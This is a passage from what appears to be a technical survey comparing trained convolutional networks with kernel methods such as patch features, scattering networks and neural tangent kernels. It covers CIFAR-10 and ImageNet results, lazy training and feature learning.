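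Patch features fall between the two explanations. Like a kernel designed beforehand, they do not depend on the labels, so they do not adapt to the task. But they also capture what small pieces of photographs usually look like, which is not built into the architecture.

A decade later, Thiry and three co-authors extended the method in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*. They sampled whitened patches from the training pictures without clustering them. For each position in a new picture, their system marks the 40% of stored patches nearest to the patch there, then averages the marks over nearby positions and passes the result to a linear classifier. The inner product of two pictures' averaged marks is a kernel. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82.5% with 2,048 stored patches, 85.6% with 10,000 and 86.7% with 60,000.

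Replacing the patches with random noise lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, to 78.6%. Using patches from ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10 lowered it by only 0.4 points at 2,048 patches, so the useful information is mostly about photographs in general rather than CIFAR-10's classes. Training the 2,048-patch version end to end, so that the labels could adjust the filters, changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. In this shallow architecture, training the filters on the task therefore adds almost nothing once they are patches of real pictures. AlexNet, which has several trained layers, still did better on CIFAR-10, at 89.1%.

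Thiry and colleagues argue that every accurate kernel method for images depends on a step computed from the training images. They report that such a step improves three other methods by 5 to 8 points. For the Myrtle5 kernel, the step is whitening the images.

### Wavelets and the ImageNet results

*Scattering networks*, which the mathematician Stéphane Mallat introduced, take nothing from the data except the weights of the final classifier. Their filters are *wavelets*, short waves that fade out on both sides. One basic wavelet, rotated and stretched, gives a filter ψ for each direction and scale. The network convolves the picture x with a wavelet, takes the absolute value, and averages with a broad, smooth window φ:

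S₁ = |x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ φ

where ∗ stands for convolution. The absolute value is needed for the same reason as in the networks of Jarrett and colleagues: without it, the average of a wave is close to zero. Averaging makes the result tolerant of small shifts but discards detail about where within the window the edges lie. A second layer recovers some of this detail by applying another wavelet before the averaging:

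S₂ = ||x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂| ∗ φ

A linear classifier or an SVM then takes all these averages as input. The design builds in local filters, tolerance to shifts and a hierarchy of scales, which are much the same assumptions a convolutional network makes.

Thiry and colleagues report that a 2015 version that also handles rotations scored 82.2% on CIFAR-10. This equals the score of the best patch features of 2011 and is slightly above the 80.5% that Coates and Ng list for a deep network trained on the labels in the same year, but it is 7 points below AlexNet.

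Scattering networks fell much further behind on ImageNet. Thiry and colleagues list these accuracies for frozen features, where top-1 counts only the single best guess:

| Frozen features | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-layer network with random weights | 18.9% | not given |
| Scattering network | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| 2,048 patches, pictures of 64 by 64 pixels | 33.2% | 54.3% |
| 2,048 patches, pictures of 128 by 128 pixels | 36.0% | 57.6% |

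None of these systems comes close to AlexNet, which reached a top-5 accuracy of 83.6% in 2012. Training doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Thiry and colleagues describe their result as better than all earlier ones without a learned representation, but the best Fisher-vector system in the 2012 contest reached 73.8%. The Fisher-vector systems also used the labels only to fit a linear classifier. So at least 16 of the 26 points between the patch features and AlexNet can be gained with more and better fixed features.

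The number of features probably explains much of this. Limited computing power kept Thiry and colleagues to 2,048 patches on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number from 2,048 to 60,000 had added about 4 points. The random network's 18.9% is even harder to interpret. In the theorem of Daniely and colleagues, the number of channels sufficient to approximate the kernel grows with the square of the depth, so nine random layers of ordinary width may approximate their kernel poorly.

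### Frozen random filters in modern networks

Some more recent networks can keep random filters and lose little accuracy if their other layers are trained. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, froze all the spatial filters (those larger than 1 by 1) at their random starting values and trained everything else. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, ResNet-101, a wide ResNet-50 and MobileNet v2 lost between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points of accuracy, but other networks, such as ResNet-18, lost at least 16. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 lost 35 points and the other architectures lost between 3 and 8.

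The networks that lost little contain 1 by 1 convolutions after their spatial ones. A 1 by 1 convolution computes weighted sums of the maps at each position. Because convolution is linear, a weighted sum of the outputs of several filters equals the output of one new filter, which is the same weighted sum of the filters themselves:

a₁(f₁ ∗ x) + a₂(f₂ ∗ x) = (a₁f₁ + a₂f₂) ∗ x

A 3 by 3 filter on a single map has nine weights, so a weighted sum of nine random filters can almost always reproduce any other. By training the weights of this sum, a₁, a₂ and so on, the network can in effect train its filters without changing the random ones. In practice, normalisation and ReLU often come between the random filters and the layer that sums their outputs, so the equivalence is only approximate.

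To remove that complication, Gavrikov and Keuper put a 1 by 1 convolution directly after every spatial convolution in a 20-layer ResNet. The gap closed steadily as they increased the number of random filters per output. With 128 random filters per output, the frozen network scored 91.9% on CIFAR-10, against 91.6% for the original network with all its filters trained. On CIFAR-100 it scored 61.3% against 60.8%. They suggest that the frozen filters limit overfitting, since trained filters in the last layers tend to collapse into a few repeated patterns. On ImageNet, a similar change to an 18-layer network did not beat the original.

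The 1 by 1 layers in these networks train on the labels and change the representation at every level, so the networks are not fixed kernels, and their accuracy is no evidence that architecture alone is enough. The experiment isolates the value of learning the spatial patterns. That value is small for 3 by 3 filters and grows with filter size, because useful large filters have more structure than independent random weights provide.

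## The same network trained fully and trained as a kernel

Freezing a network's filters changes both which weights it can train and whether its representation adapts to the task. A closer comparison is to train every weight of one architecture on the same images and vary only how far the tangent kernel moves. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that multiplying the network's output by a constant is enough to control this movement.

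### Scaling the output

Take a network with output f(w, x), and let w₀ be its random starting weights. Instead of f, train

F(w, x) = α [f(w, x) − f(w₀, x)]

for some fixed number α, and divide the loss by α² so that training takes about as long for every α. The subtraction makes F zero at the start. If the label is 1 and α is 1,000, f has to change by only 0.001 for F to match the label. The weights then move so little that f stays almost linear in them and its gradient hardly changes. With squared error, training therefore gives nearly the same predictions as kernel regression with the starting tangent kernel. If α is 1, f has to change by a full unit, and the gradient can change a great deal along the way.

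To find out how large α must be, Chizat and colleagues compare how quickly the loss falls with how quickly the gradient of f changes. With squared error, training is lazy if

|y| · ‖∇²f‖ / (α ‖∇f‖²) ≪ 1

where y is the list of labels, and ∇f and ∇²f are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights at the start. High curvature makes the linear approximation fail sooner. A large gradient helps it hold, because a short step then changes the output enough. They also prove that, over a fixed training time, the weights move a distance proportional to 1/α, and F differs from its linear approximation by a similar proportion. The width of the network does not appear in the condition, which applies to almost any smooth model. Very wide networks are lazy under the tangent kernel's scaling because that scaling makes the ratio small even when α is 1.

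Chizat and colleagues then trained VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with values of α from 1 to 10 million. Test accuracy fell as α rose and then levelled off. They repeated the two extremes with wider networks:

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
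| ResNet-18, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The gaps of 28 and 34 points overstate the value of feature learning, because the lazy networks did not fit their training images, whereas kernel regression would have fitted them exactly. The lazy networks fell short because the starting kernel is poorly conditioned. Some of its eigenvalues are very small, and gradient descent learns the corresponding patterns extremely slowly.

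Lee had the same problem with a linearised convolutional network that used global average pooling. After more than 10 million steps, it had a training accuracy below 90% and a test accuracy of about 70%. Directly solving the equations for the infinitely wide version gave 77% test accuracy. Pooling over a whole CIFAR-10 image worsens the conditioning by a factor of 1,024, the number of pixels. A lazy network trained by gradient descent can therefore be much less accurate than the kernel it approximates, and comparing the two is fair only if both fit the training data.

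### Checking whether the kernel moved

A large α does not guarantee that a real network is lazy, so researchers also measure what happened during training. Chizat and colleagues found that in their lazy networks, 100% of ReLU units were active for the same inputs before and after training.

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, measured the kernel itself. They computed the tangent kernel Θ for all pairs of test pictures before and after training, and took the relative change

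‖Θ_end − Θ_start‖ / ‖Θ_start‖

where the squared norm is the sum of the squares of all the entries. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, used a distance that ignores the overall size of the kernel:

S = 1 − Σᵢⱼ Θᵢⱼ Θ′ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Θᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Θ′ᵢⱼ²)

Θ and Θ′ are the kernel tables at two points in training, and S is 0 if one table is a multiple of the other.

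The two measures can give very different results. If training doubled every gradient and changed nothing else, every entry of the kernel would grow fourfold, so the relative change would be 3 while S would be 0. This scaling would not change the predictions of exact kernel regression, because the constant cancels in k(x, X) K⁻¹ y. S is therefore more relevant to accuracy, although neither measure shows whether the change was useful.

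### Which architectures benefit from feature learning

Geiger and colleagues varied α over 11 orders of magnitude, along with the width h (the number of units per layer), and found that the product α√h determines the regime. In their networks, the input to each hidden unit changes at a rate proportional to 1/(α√h), while a lazy network finishes training in a time that does not depend on α or h. So when α√h is large, training ends before any unit's input has changed noticeably. When it is small, the units must change a lot to fit the labels. Near the border between the regimes, the change in the kernel is about as large as the initial kernel.

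To compare accuracy, they trained each network in both regimes on two-class tasks with 10,000 training images. They made most of these tasks by merging the original classes into two groups.

| Network | Data | Better regime |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | Lazy |
| Fully connected | FashionMNIST | Lazy |
| Fully connected | EMNIST (handwritten letters) | Lazy |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | Lazy |
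| Fully connected | MNIST, compressed to 10 numbers per picture | Feature learning, by a small margin |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Feature learning |
| Convolutional | FashionMNIST | Unclear |

On uncompressed pictures, the fully connected networks did better with a frozen kernel every time. This result reversed on compressed digits, so the frozen kernel's advantage depends on the form of the input. The evidence on convolutional networks is more limited because it comes from one design with four hidden layers. On FashionMNIST, that network did best in a narrow range of intermediate values of α.

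Geiger and colleagues also trained 10 to 20 copies of each network from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. Averaging improved accuracy in both regimes, and the accuracy of the average hardly depended on width. So a wider network is more accurate mainly because its predictions depend less on the random starting weights.

### Training and architecture in a two-by-two table

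Lee's experiments allow the same comparison on CIFAR-10, with all ten classes and 45,000 training images. The fully connected network has three layers of 2,048 units, and the convolutional network has eight layers of 512 channels followed by global average pooling. Both were trained on squared error with a small learning rate, no weight decay and no augmentation. A wide network trained this way should resemble its tangent kernel.

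| Architecture | Fixed tangent kernel | Network, all layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Convolutional | 77.0% | 80.6% |

Training lowers the accuracy of the fully connected architecture by 12.1 points and raises that of the convolutional one by 3.6. Switching to convolution gains 18.7 points with a fixed kernel and 34.4 points with a trained network. Architecture and training therefore don't contribute independently. The effect of training differs between the two rows by 15.7 points, almost as much as the gain from convolution with a fixed kernel. The small networks that Daniely and colleagues tested in 2017 showed the same pattern.

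The size of the training effect depends heavily on the training settings. The next table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between Lee's networks and their fixed tangent kernels, and adds a convolutional network without pooling. The best settings allow a larger learning rate, weight decay and early stopping.

| Architecture | One network, small learning rate | Average of 64 such networks | One network, best settings |
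|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −12.1 | −0.1 | −2.8 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | −6.1 | +4.5 | +10.7 |
| Convolutional, global pooling | +3.6 | +8.2 | +5.4 |

Averaging the predictions of 64 fully connected networks removed almost all of the deficit. So most of it came from the random starting weights, which add noise to any single network's predictions but not to those of the infinitely wide kernel. Even after averaging, training the representation did not help the fully connected network, though it helped both kinds of convolutional network.

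After ZCA whitening, the pooled tangent kernel reached 83.2% and the matching network 83.8%, so the network's advantage shrank from 3.6 points to 0.6. The Myrtle kernels also came much closer to their networks after whitening. For fully connected networks, augmentation can reverse the result. In the earlier table from Lee's study, the trained network beat the best fixed kernel by 7 points on augmented images.

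The convolutional network without pooling gains the most from training, 10.7 points. Without pooling, sharing filters does not change the kernel of the infinitely wide network, so the network has prior knowledge that its kernel cannot use. To test whether ordinary networks use the shared filters, Lee shifted and cropped the test pictures. A wide unpooled network lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, but a narrower one with 128 channels and weight decay, which is further from the kernel regime, lost it much more slowly.

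With its best settings, the unpooled network reached 77.5%, slightly more than the pooled tangent kernel's 77.0%, so training in effect made up for the missing pooling layer. On augmented images, the trained networks with and without pooling were 1 point apart, while the fixed kernels were 11.6 points apart. Part of the benefit of this architecture therefore appears only when the representation is trained, and neither training nor built-in prior knowledge explains that part alone.

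### Why feature learning can hurt

*Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for the fully connected results. The paper studies a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If the network starts with small weights or trains with slight weight decay, it ends up using at most about n distinct units for n training examples, however wide it is. Many units turn towards the same few directions, which makes the representation *sparse*.

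A ReLU unit has a kink where it switches on, so a sum of a few such units is not very smooth. The lazy network's output is a sum of about n kernel functions, one for each training example. Each kernel function averages over units pointing in all directions, so it is smoother than a single unit.

A simple case is learning to output the constant 1 everywhere on a sphere. A network whose units have no constant terms needs units pointing in every direction to do this, because with only a few directions its output has bumps between them.

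Petrini and colleagues estimated how quickly the test error falls when the inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions and the target function is smooth. The error is proportional to n^(−β), with

- β = 2 + 2/(d − 1) for the tangent kernel,
- β = 1 + 3/(d − 1) for the network that learns features.

In five dimensions these exponents are 2.5 and 1.75, so ten times as much data reduces the error by a factor of about 316 in the lazy regime and 56 with feature learning. In two dimensions the exponents are equal, and for rough target functions the two regimes do not differ in any dimension. The formulas come from scaling arguments, not a complete proof, but they agreed with numerical experiments in two, three and five dimensions.

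Photographs differ from random functions on a sphere, so the next question is in which directions the correct label varies smoothly. Petrini and colleagues consider small deformations, in which nearby pixels move slightly and together, as if someone had printed the picture on rubber and stretched it a little. Such a change leaves a cat looking like a cat. They measured a network's sensitivity to these deformations with the ratio

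R = E|f(τx) − f(x)|² / E|f(x + η) − f(x)|²

Here τx is a deformed picture in which pixels have moved by one position on average, and η is random noise of the same size as the change the deformation makes. A low value means the network responds less to deformations than to noise.

On MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, R was lower in the lazy regime than under feature learning at every training set size they tried. In an illustration with 32 CIFAR-10 pictures, feature learning also made the units of a fully connected network cluster into a few directions. Earlier work had linked lower sensitivity to deformations with higher accuracy across many architectures. This evidence fits their explanation, which they call plausible, but it is only a correlation. Feature learning also helped these networks by making them less sensitive to pixels at the edge of the picture, but on these datasets the harm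 outweighed that benefit.

The argument does not explain why feature learning helps convolutional networks. Petrini and colleagues point out that the best architectures often have no pooling layers and are not stable under deformations before training, so the architecture alone does not give them the necessary smoothness. They become more stable as they learn features. In 2022, Petrini and colleagues still could not explain why sparse features improve stability in those networks and reduce it in fully connected ones.

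### Tasks on which the kernel wins

The labels matter as much as the architecture. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) kept the CIFAR-10 pictures but replaced the labels. They labelled each picture +1 or −1 by the sign of one eigenfunction of a network's tangent kernel, computed at the starting weights. A kernel method needs more examples to learn an eigenfunction with a smaller eigenvalue, so choosing eigenfunctions with successively smaller eigenvalues gives a series of tasks that become harder for the linearised network.

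The tasks also became harder for the ordinary networks, in the same order, but the linearised networks were much more accurate. The labels were designed to favour the kernel, so this result doesn't show that kernels are better in general. It does show that the advantage of full training depends on the task. In another set of tasks, where a flat boundary separated the two classes, the ordinary networks were much more accurate, although Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had again used the kernel to construct the tasks.

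They then tracked the kernel during training to see why. In a small convolutional network, the labels came to lie much more along the kernel's 50 leading eigenvectors, with most of the change in a single direction. The *alignment* of the kernel with a labelling f is the average of f(x) Θ(x, x′) f(x′) over pairs of pictures, which is high when pictures with the same label are similar under Θ. Training increased the alignment with the network's own labels much more than with any other function. Roughly, it added a term to the kernel that makes two pictures more similar if they share a label.

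Such a term helps if the network can also tell which new pictures share the label, and it hurts if the network has memorised the training pictures in a way that does not carry over to new ones. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested this on the 400th eigenfunction with a ResNet-18, comparing its starting kernel with its kernel after training. The trained kernel fitted the training labels much faster than the starting kernel, but its test accuracy was much lower, about the same as the network's. Kernels from only a few passes into training were already much worse than the starting one. When the labels instead divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, the same kind of change greatly improved the test accuracy of some networks.

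They concluded that researchers should ask which properties of standard tasks make networks adapt to them so well. The question bears on both explanations, because if feature learning helps on photographs but hurts on some other labellings of the same photographs, its value depends on a match between the task and what the architecture tends to learn.

### How quickly the kernel changes

Fort and colleagues measured when a network learns its kernel. Their main experiments used ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network with residual connections, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained a network normally up to some point, replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, and continued training only the approximation. This second stage is kernel learning, using the kernel the network learned in the first stage.

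The kernel changed fastest at the beginning of training. Within three or four epochs (passes through the training set), it outperformed the starting kernel by a factor of three. It then changed at a slower, steady rate. After 15% to 45% of training, the learned kernel performed as well as full training. Other convolutional networks gave similar results.

The early phase also determined which region of weight space the network ended up in. Fort and colleagues copied a partly trained network and continued training each copy with the pictures in a different random order. When they made the copies after two or three epochs, the loss stayed low along the straight line in weight space between the final networks. Copies made earlier ended in separate regions.

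The results suggest that much of feature learning happens early in training, and that the network then behaves more like a kernel method whose kernel suits the task. Similarly, Geiger and colleagues used a trained network's final tangent kernel for ordinary kernel learning and got about the same test error as the network. However, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues saw the kernel adapt just as quickly early in training to labels on which adapting was harmful.

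### The gap at different amounts of data

The advantage of feature learning usually grows with the training set. Geiger and colleagues describe a companion experiment in which a convolutional network learned MNIST in both regimes. Its error fell in proportion to p^(−1/3) in the lazy regime and p^(−1/2) with feature learning, where p is the number of training pictures. Halving the error therefore took eight times as many pictures in the lazy regime and four times as many with feature learning. Feature learning had the lower error at every size they tested, and the ratio between the two errors grew with p.

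Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also found, on the two-class version of CIFAR-10, that some networks were much more accurate than their linear approximations, but mostly with larger training sets. A network can fit a small training set without moving far from its starting weights, so the linear approximation stays close to the network. This also helps explain why the CNTK did comparatively well on training sets of a few hundred pictures. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) also reports a gap between networks and tangent kernels that grows with the amount of training data.

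Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared a Wide ResNet, a residual network with extra channels, with its tangent kernel on CIFAR-10. The two models' errors fell at similar rates up to about 10,000 training images and diverged after that. On some artificial tasks with simple hidden structure, the network began to outperform the kernel after about 1,000 examples and became better by orders of magnitude. Experiments with small subsets of CIFAR-10 may therefore miss most of the value of feature learning. This also limits what Geiger and colleagues' comparisons can show, since they used 10,000 images.

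### The amount of change and its usefulness

Göring and colleagues distinguish how much a network's features change from how much that change improves its predictions. They measure the improvement by the *feature learning gap*, which is the tangent kernel's test error minus the network's test error for the same number of examples. They measure the change by the distance between the tangent kernels before and after training, much as Fort and colleagues did.

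They then trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and with randomly shuffled ones. Nothing a network learns from shuffled labels can help it classify new pictures, but the distance between the starting and final kernels did not distinguish the two cases. Neither did a related measure, which counts how many of the last hidden layer's main patterns the network's output uses.

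On one of the artificial tasks, the kernel did at first move more with correct labels than with shuffled ones. Göring and colleagues removed this difference by rescaling the network's output, as α does, and the test error hardly changed. How much the kernel moves can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale that has little effect on test error.

Feature learning can still help. The network on the artificial task beat its kernel by a very large margin. But crediting a network's accuracy to feature learning requires comparing it with the accuracy of the fixed kernel, as in Lee's tables, not just showing that the network's kernel moved. A network can also do well when its kernel changes little, if the starting kernel already suits the task.

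### Infinite width with feature learning

One objection to studying the kernels of infinitely wide networks is that a fixed kernel cannot adapt to the task, so it leaves out what makes networks good. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), Yang and Hu agree, calling the lack of feature learning "a fatal weakness" of the NTK as a model of real networks. But they attribute it to how the network's weights and learning rate scale with width, not to infinite width itself.

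A network with one hidden layer of m units shows the difference:

f(x) = c Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢ · x)

Suppose a network's output is c times the sum of its m units' outputs, and the network's output has to change by 1, with every unit changing equally. If c = 1/√m, as in the tangent kernel's limit, each unit's output needs to change by only 1/√m. That change shrinks to zero as m grows, so the kernel stays fixed in the limit. If c = 1/m, each unit's output has to change by about 1 however large m is, so the units keep adapting even at infinite width. This scaling gives the *mean-field* limit.

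Chizat and colleagues tested both scalings on artificial data labelled by a network with three hidden units. With the factor 1/√m, test error rose as they added units, but with 1/m it stayed close to zero.

Yang and Hu extended the analysis to deep networks. They considered a family of rules for scaling each layer's multipliers, starting weights and learning rates with width, and sorted them into those that lead to a fixed kernel and those that allow feature learning. The standard rule leads to a fixed kernel. *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) explains that under this rule the representation stays roughly constant if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the width.

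They proposed another rule, the *Maximal Update Parametrization*, which lets every layer learn as much as possible without its values growing out of control as the network widens. They found that its infinite-width limit was a good model of feature learning in experiments on word representations and on learning from a handful of examples. Infinite width therefore does not rule out feature learning, though these experiments do not measure how much feature learning adds to accuracy on photographs. The scores of conjugate and tangent kernels thus describe an architecture under one particular scaling, not everything an infinitely wide version could do.

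### Trained networks as kernel machines

*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Pedro Domingos, 2020) proves that gradient descent produces a predictor of approximately kernel form, whatever the architecture or number of layers. This seems at first to remove the contrast between networks and kernels.

The derivation starts from the tangent kernel's equation for how a network's output changes during training. Let Θₜ be the tangent kernel at time t, and let ℓᵢ′(t) be the derivative of the loss on training picture i with respect to the network's output, which for squared error is the output minus the label. Jacot and colleagues proved that Θₜ stays constant in the infinite-width limit. Domingos lets it change and adds up the changes in the output over the whole of training:

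f_T(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ ℓᵢ′(t) Θₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

The *path kernel* is the total of the tangent kernel over training, P(x, xᵢ) = ∫ Θₜ(x, xᵢ) dt. With it, we can write the prediction as

f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ P(x, xᵢ)

This has the form of a kernel predictor. It compares the new picture with every training picture, multiplies each similarity by a coefficient aᵢ, and adds the results to the untrained network's output f₀(x). Two pictures are similar under P if small changes to the network's weights affected its outputs for both pictures in similar ways throughout training.

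The word "approximately" is needed for two reasons. First, the formula is exact only for infinitely small training steps, and real steps are finite. Second, the weights aᵢ can change with the new picture x, which an ordinary kernel method does not allow. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) gives aᵢ as an average of −ℓᵢ′ along the training path, weighted by the tangent kernel between picture i and x. If the tangent kernel stays constant during training, it cancels from the average, so aᵢ no longer depends on x and the formula becomes ordinary kernel learning with the NTK.

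*Can neural networks extrapolate?* also states the theorem for twice-differentiable models, which strictly speaking excludes ReLU networks. Changing the learning rate during training, as most practitioners do, is less of a problem because, as *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) shows, it only adds a factor inside the integral.

The path kernel depends on the route that the weights took, which the training labels determined, so nobody can compute it without first training the network. An RBF kernel or a CNTK, by contrast, is the same for every task. The theorem therefore does not mean that a fixed kernel could match a trained network. On this view, the two families differ in whether the kernel is fixed beforehand or learned from the labels.

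A learned kernel does not guarantee accuracy. A network that has memorised shuffled labels also has a path kernel, but its predictions on new pictures are no better than guessing. The theorem therefore does not explain why convolutional networks learn such good kernels from correctly labelled photographs.

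## Trained networks with little built-in knowledge of images

Wide enough fully connected networks can compute everything that a convolutional network computes, because a convolution is a fully connected layer with a particular pattern of weights. Take a picture with two rows of three pixels, x₁ to x₃ above x₄ to x₆, and a 2 by 2 filter with weights f₁ to f₄. The filter fits in two positions, and a fully connected layer gives the same two outputs if its weights are

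| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | f₁ | f₂ | 0 | f₃ | f₄ | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0 | f₁ | f₂ | 0 | f₃ | f₄ |

In a convolutional layer's weight matrix, the zeros encode locality and the repeated values encode weight sharing. Gradient descent could in principle find such weights by itself. If it did, training could supply the knowledge that people otherwise build into the architecture.

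### Fully connected networks on CIFAR-10

In practice, fully connected networks are far less accurate than convolutional networks when trained on 50,000 images. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) trained fully connected networks with modern methods, including residual connections and a recent optimiser. They augmented the data with random crops, mirror images and MixUp, which blends two images and their labels.

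| Network, trained from random weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no augmentation | 58.1% | 30.5% | 8.7% |
| Fully connected, augmentation, 5,000 epochs | 75.4% | 50.4% | 31.7% |
| ResNet-18, augmentation | 93.2% | 75.6% | 69.7% |

The 58.1% in the first row is about what the Gaussian kernel and the fully connected tangent kernel score on CIFAR-10, so without augmentation, training the representation gains next to nothing. With augmentation it gains a lot. Adlam and colleagues' fully connected kernel reached only 64.1% on twenty altered copies of each picture, 11 points below the trained network, although the two did not use the same alterations. The trained network is still 18 points behind ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 38 behind on ImageNet. (The ImageNet gap is partly a matter of resolution, since Bachmann and colleagues shrank the pictures to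 64 by 64 pixels for their own networks only.)

### Solutions that training does not find

d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, asked whether the fully connected network lacks good solutions or merely fails to reach them. They trained a small convolutional network with three layers of 64 channels on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, without augmentation, and saved copies of it along the way. Then they converted each copy into a fully connected network, using the pattern of zeros and repeats shown above. At the moment of conversion, the two networks compute exactly the same function. From then on every weight is free to change, and d'Ascoli and colleagues trained each converted copy for another 100 epochs.

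| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Convolutional throughout | about 72% |
| Fully connected, ordinary random start | 55% to 57.5% |
| Fully connected, converted before any training | 62.5% |
| Fully connected, converted after about 20 epochs | above the convolutional network |
| Fully connected, converted at the end | same as the convolutional network |

Good solutions therefore exist among the fully connected networks, and some are better than the convolutional network they were converted from. They are also stable, since after conversion the training loss kept falling and the test accuracy kept rising, with no drift back towards the poor solutions. But a fully connected network that starts from ordinary random weights can fit its training pictures just as well with weights that generalise badly, and the training loss does not distinguish these from weights that generalise well.

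The converted networks stayed close to their starting weights. d'Ascoli and colleagues measured the share of the weight vector's length that lies in the non-local weights, which were zero at conversion. This share never exceeded 8%, compared with about 97% in the ordinary fully connected network. The networks that moved furthest from their starting weights lost their advantage.

In copies converted partway through training, the few non-local weights formed templates resembling silhouettes of whole objects. On their own, these templates classified images no better than chance, but they raised accuracy when combined with the local filters.

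The convolutional constraint helped mainly in about the first 20 epochs, after which the network did better without it. Fort and colleagues similarly found that the first few epochs determine which region of weight space a network ends up in. These results suggest that an architectural prior helps partly by giving training a good starting point. The 72% network was weak even for 2019, but d'Ascoli and colleagues got similar results with AlexNet on CIFAR-100.

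### Local filters from sparsity

Could a better training method find the local solutions without a convolutional start? Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, began by measuring which part of convolution matters. He compared convolutional networks with *locally connected* ones, which have the same small patches but separate weights at each position, and with fully connected ones. The deep design has eight convolutional layers and the shallow design has one, followed in both cases by two fully connected layers. These are the CIFAR-10 scores after 4,000 epochs:

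| Wiring | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 89.8% | 87.1% |
| Locally connected | 86.1% | 85.9% |
| Fully connected | 63.6% | 78.6% |

Locality adds 22 points in the deep design and 7 in the shallow one, while weight sharing adds 4 and 1. However, Neyshabur used augmentation in every run, and a network can learn some of what weight sharing builds in by training on altered copies of images, so the table may understate how much weight sharing helps.

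Since locality amounts to a lot of zeros, Neyshabur tried to produce it by rewarding zeros in general. His algorithm, β-LASSO, changes each training step in two ways:

1. Besides following the gradient, it moves every weight a small fixed distance towards zero. The distance is proportional to a constant λ.
2. It then sets to zero every weight whose size is below βλ.

A weight stays nonzero only if the gradient keeps pushing it away from zero. With β = 50, the shallow fully connected network reached 85.2% accuracy, up from 78.6% and less than a percentage point below the locally connected version. Without the second change (β = 0), it reached 82.5%.

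β-LASSO also changed the first-layer filters. Under ordinary training, each unit used the whole picture, with similar weights on neighbouring pixels. Under β-LASSO, most units connected only to a small neighbourhood and skipped some pixels within it, presumably because adjacent pixels contain nearly the same information.

Neyshabur's reason for trying sparsity was a bound from the theory of description length, which says that a model that takes few bits to write down should generalise well. With probability at least 1 − δ,

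test error ≤ training error + √((kb + ℓ + log(2n/δ)) / 2m)

Here n is the number of available weights, k the number of distinct values the network uses, b the bits per value, m the number of training examples, and ℓ the bits it takes to record which connection uses which value. An unused connection adds almost nothing to the bound, because n enters only through logarithms. The bound is far too loose to predict anything here, so it serves only as motivation. With a million distinct 16-bit weights and 50,000 pictures, its second term is above 12, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound does suggest that weight sharing is harder to learn than locality because recording an irregular pattern of sharing takes about as many bits as the sharing saves.

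β-LASSO itself knows nothing about images. Neyshabur points out that shuffling the pixels would not change its results. But the augmentation has to happen before the shuffling, when a crop is still a crop, so the training data did contain knowledge about images. The shape of the network also came from a convolutional design, with a very wide first layer, and this shape alone beat a standard three-layer network by 3.5 points. Neyshabur also found that it helped to penalise the layer that replaces the convolution more heavily than the others.

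Local filters have since also emerged with another method, *iterative magnitude pruning*, which repeatedly trains a network and removes its smallest weights. In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that pruning makes the statistics of the representation less Gaussian, as sharp edges do in a picture, which favours more local filters, and that the next round of pruning strengthens the effect. Networks can also learn symmetries that nobody built in. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026), small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 became approximately equivariant.

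### Twelve million pictures in place of convolution

Bachmann and colleagues tried the more direct remedy of adding data. They pretrained their fully connected networks on ImageNet-21k, which has about 12 million labelled photographs in 11,000 classes, and then fine-tuned them on each smaller dataset.

| Pretrained fully connected network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks, no augmentation in pretraining | 69.9% | 43.0% | 15.2% |
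| 6 blocks, augmentation | 91.5% | 76.4% | 38.7% |
| 12 blocks, augmentation | 94.2% | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| 12 blocks, augmentation, 100 crops of each test picture | 95.5% | 82.6% | 51.5% |

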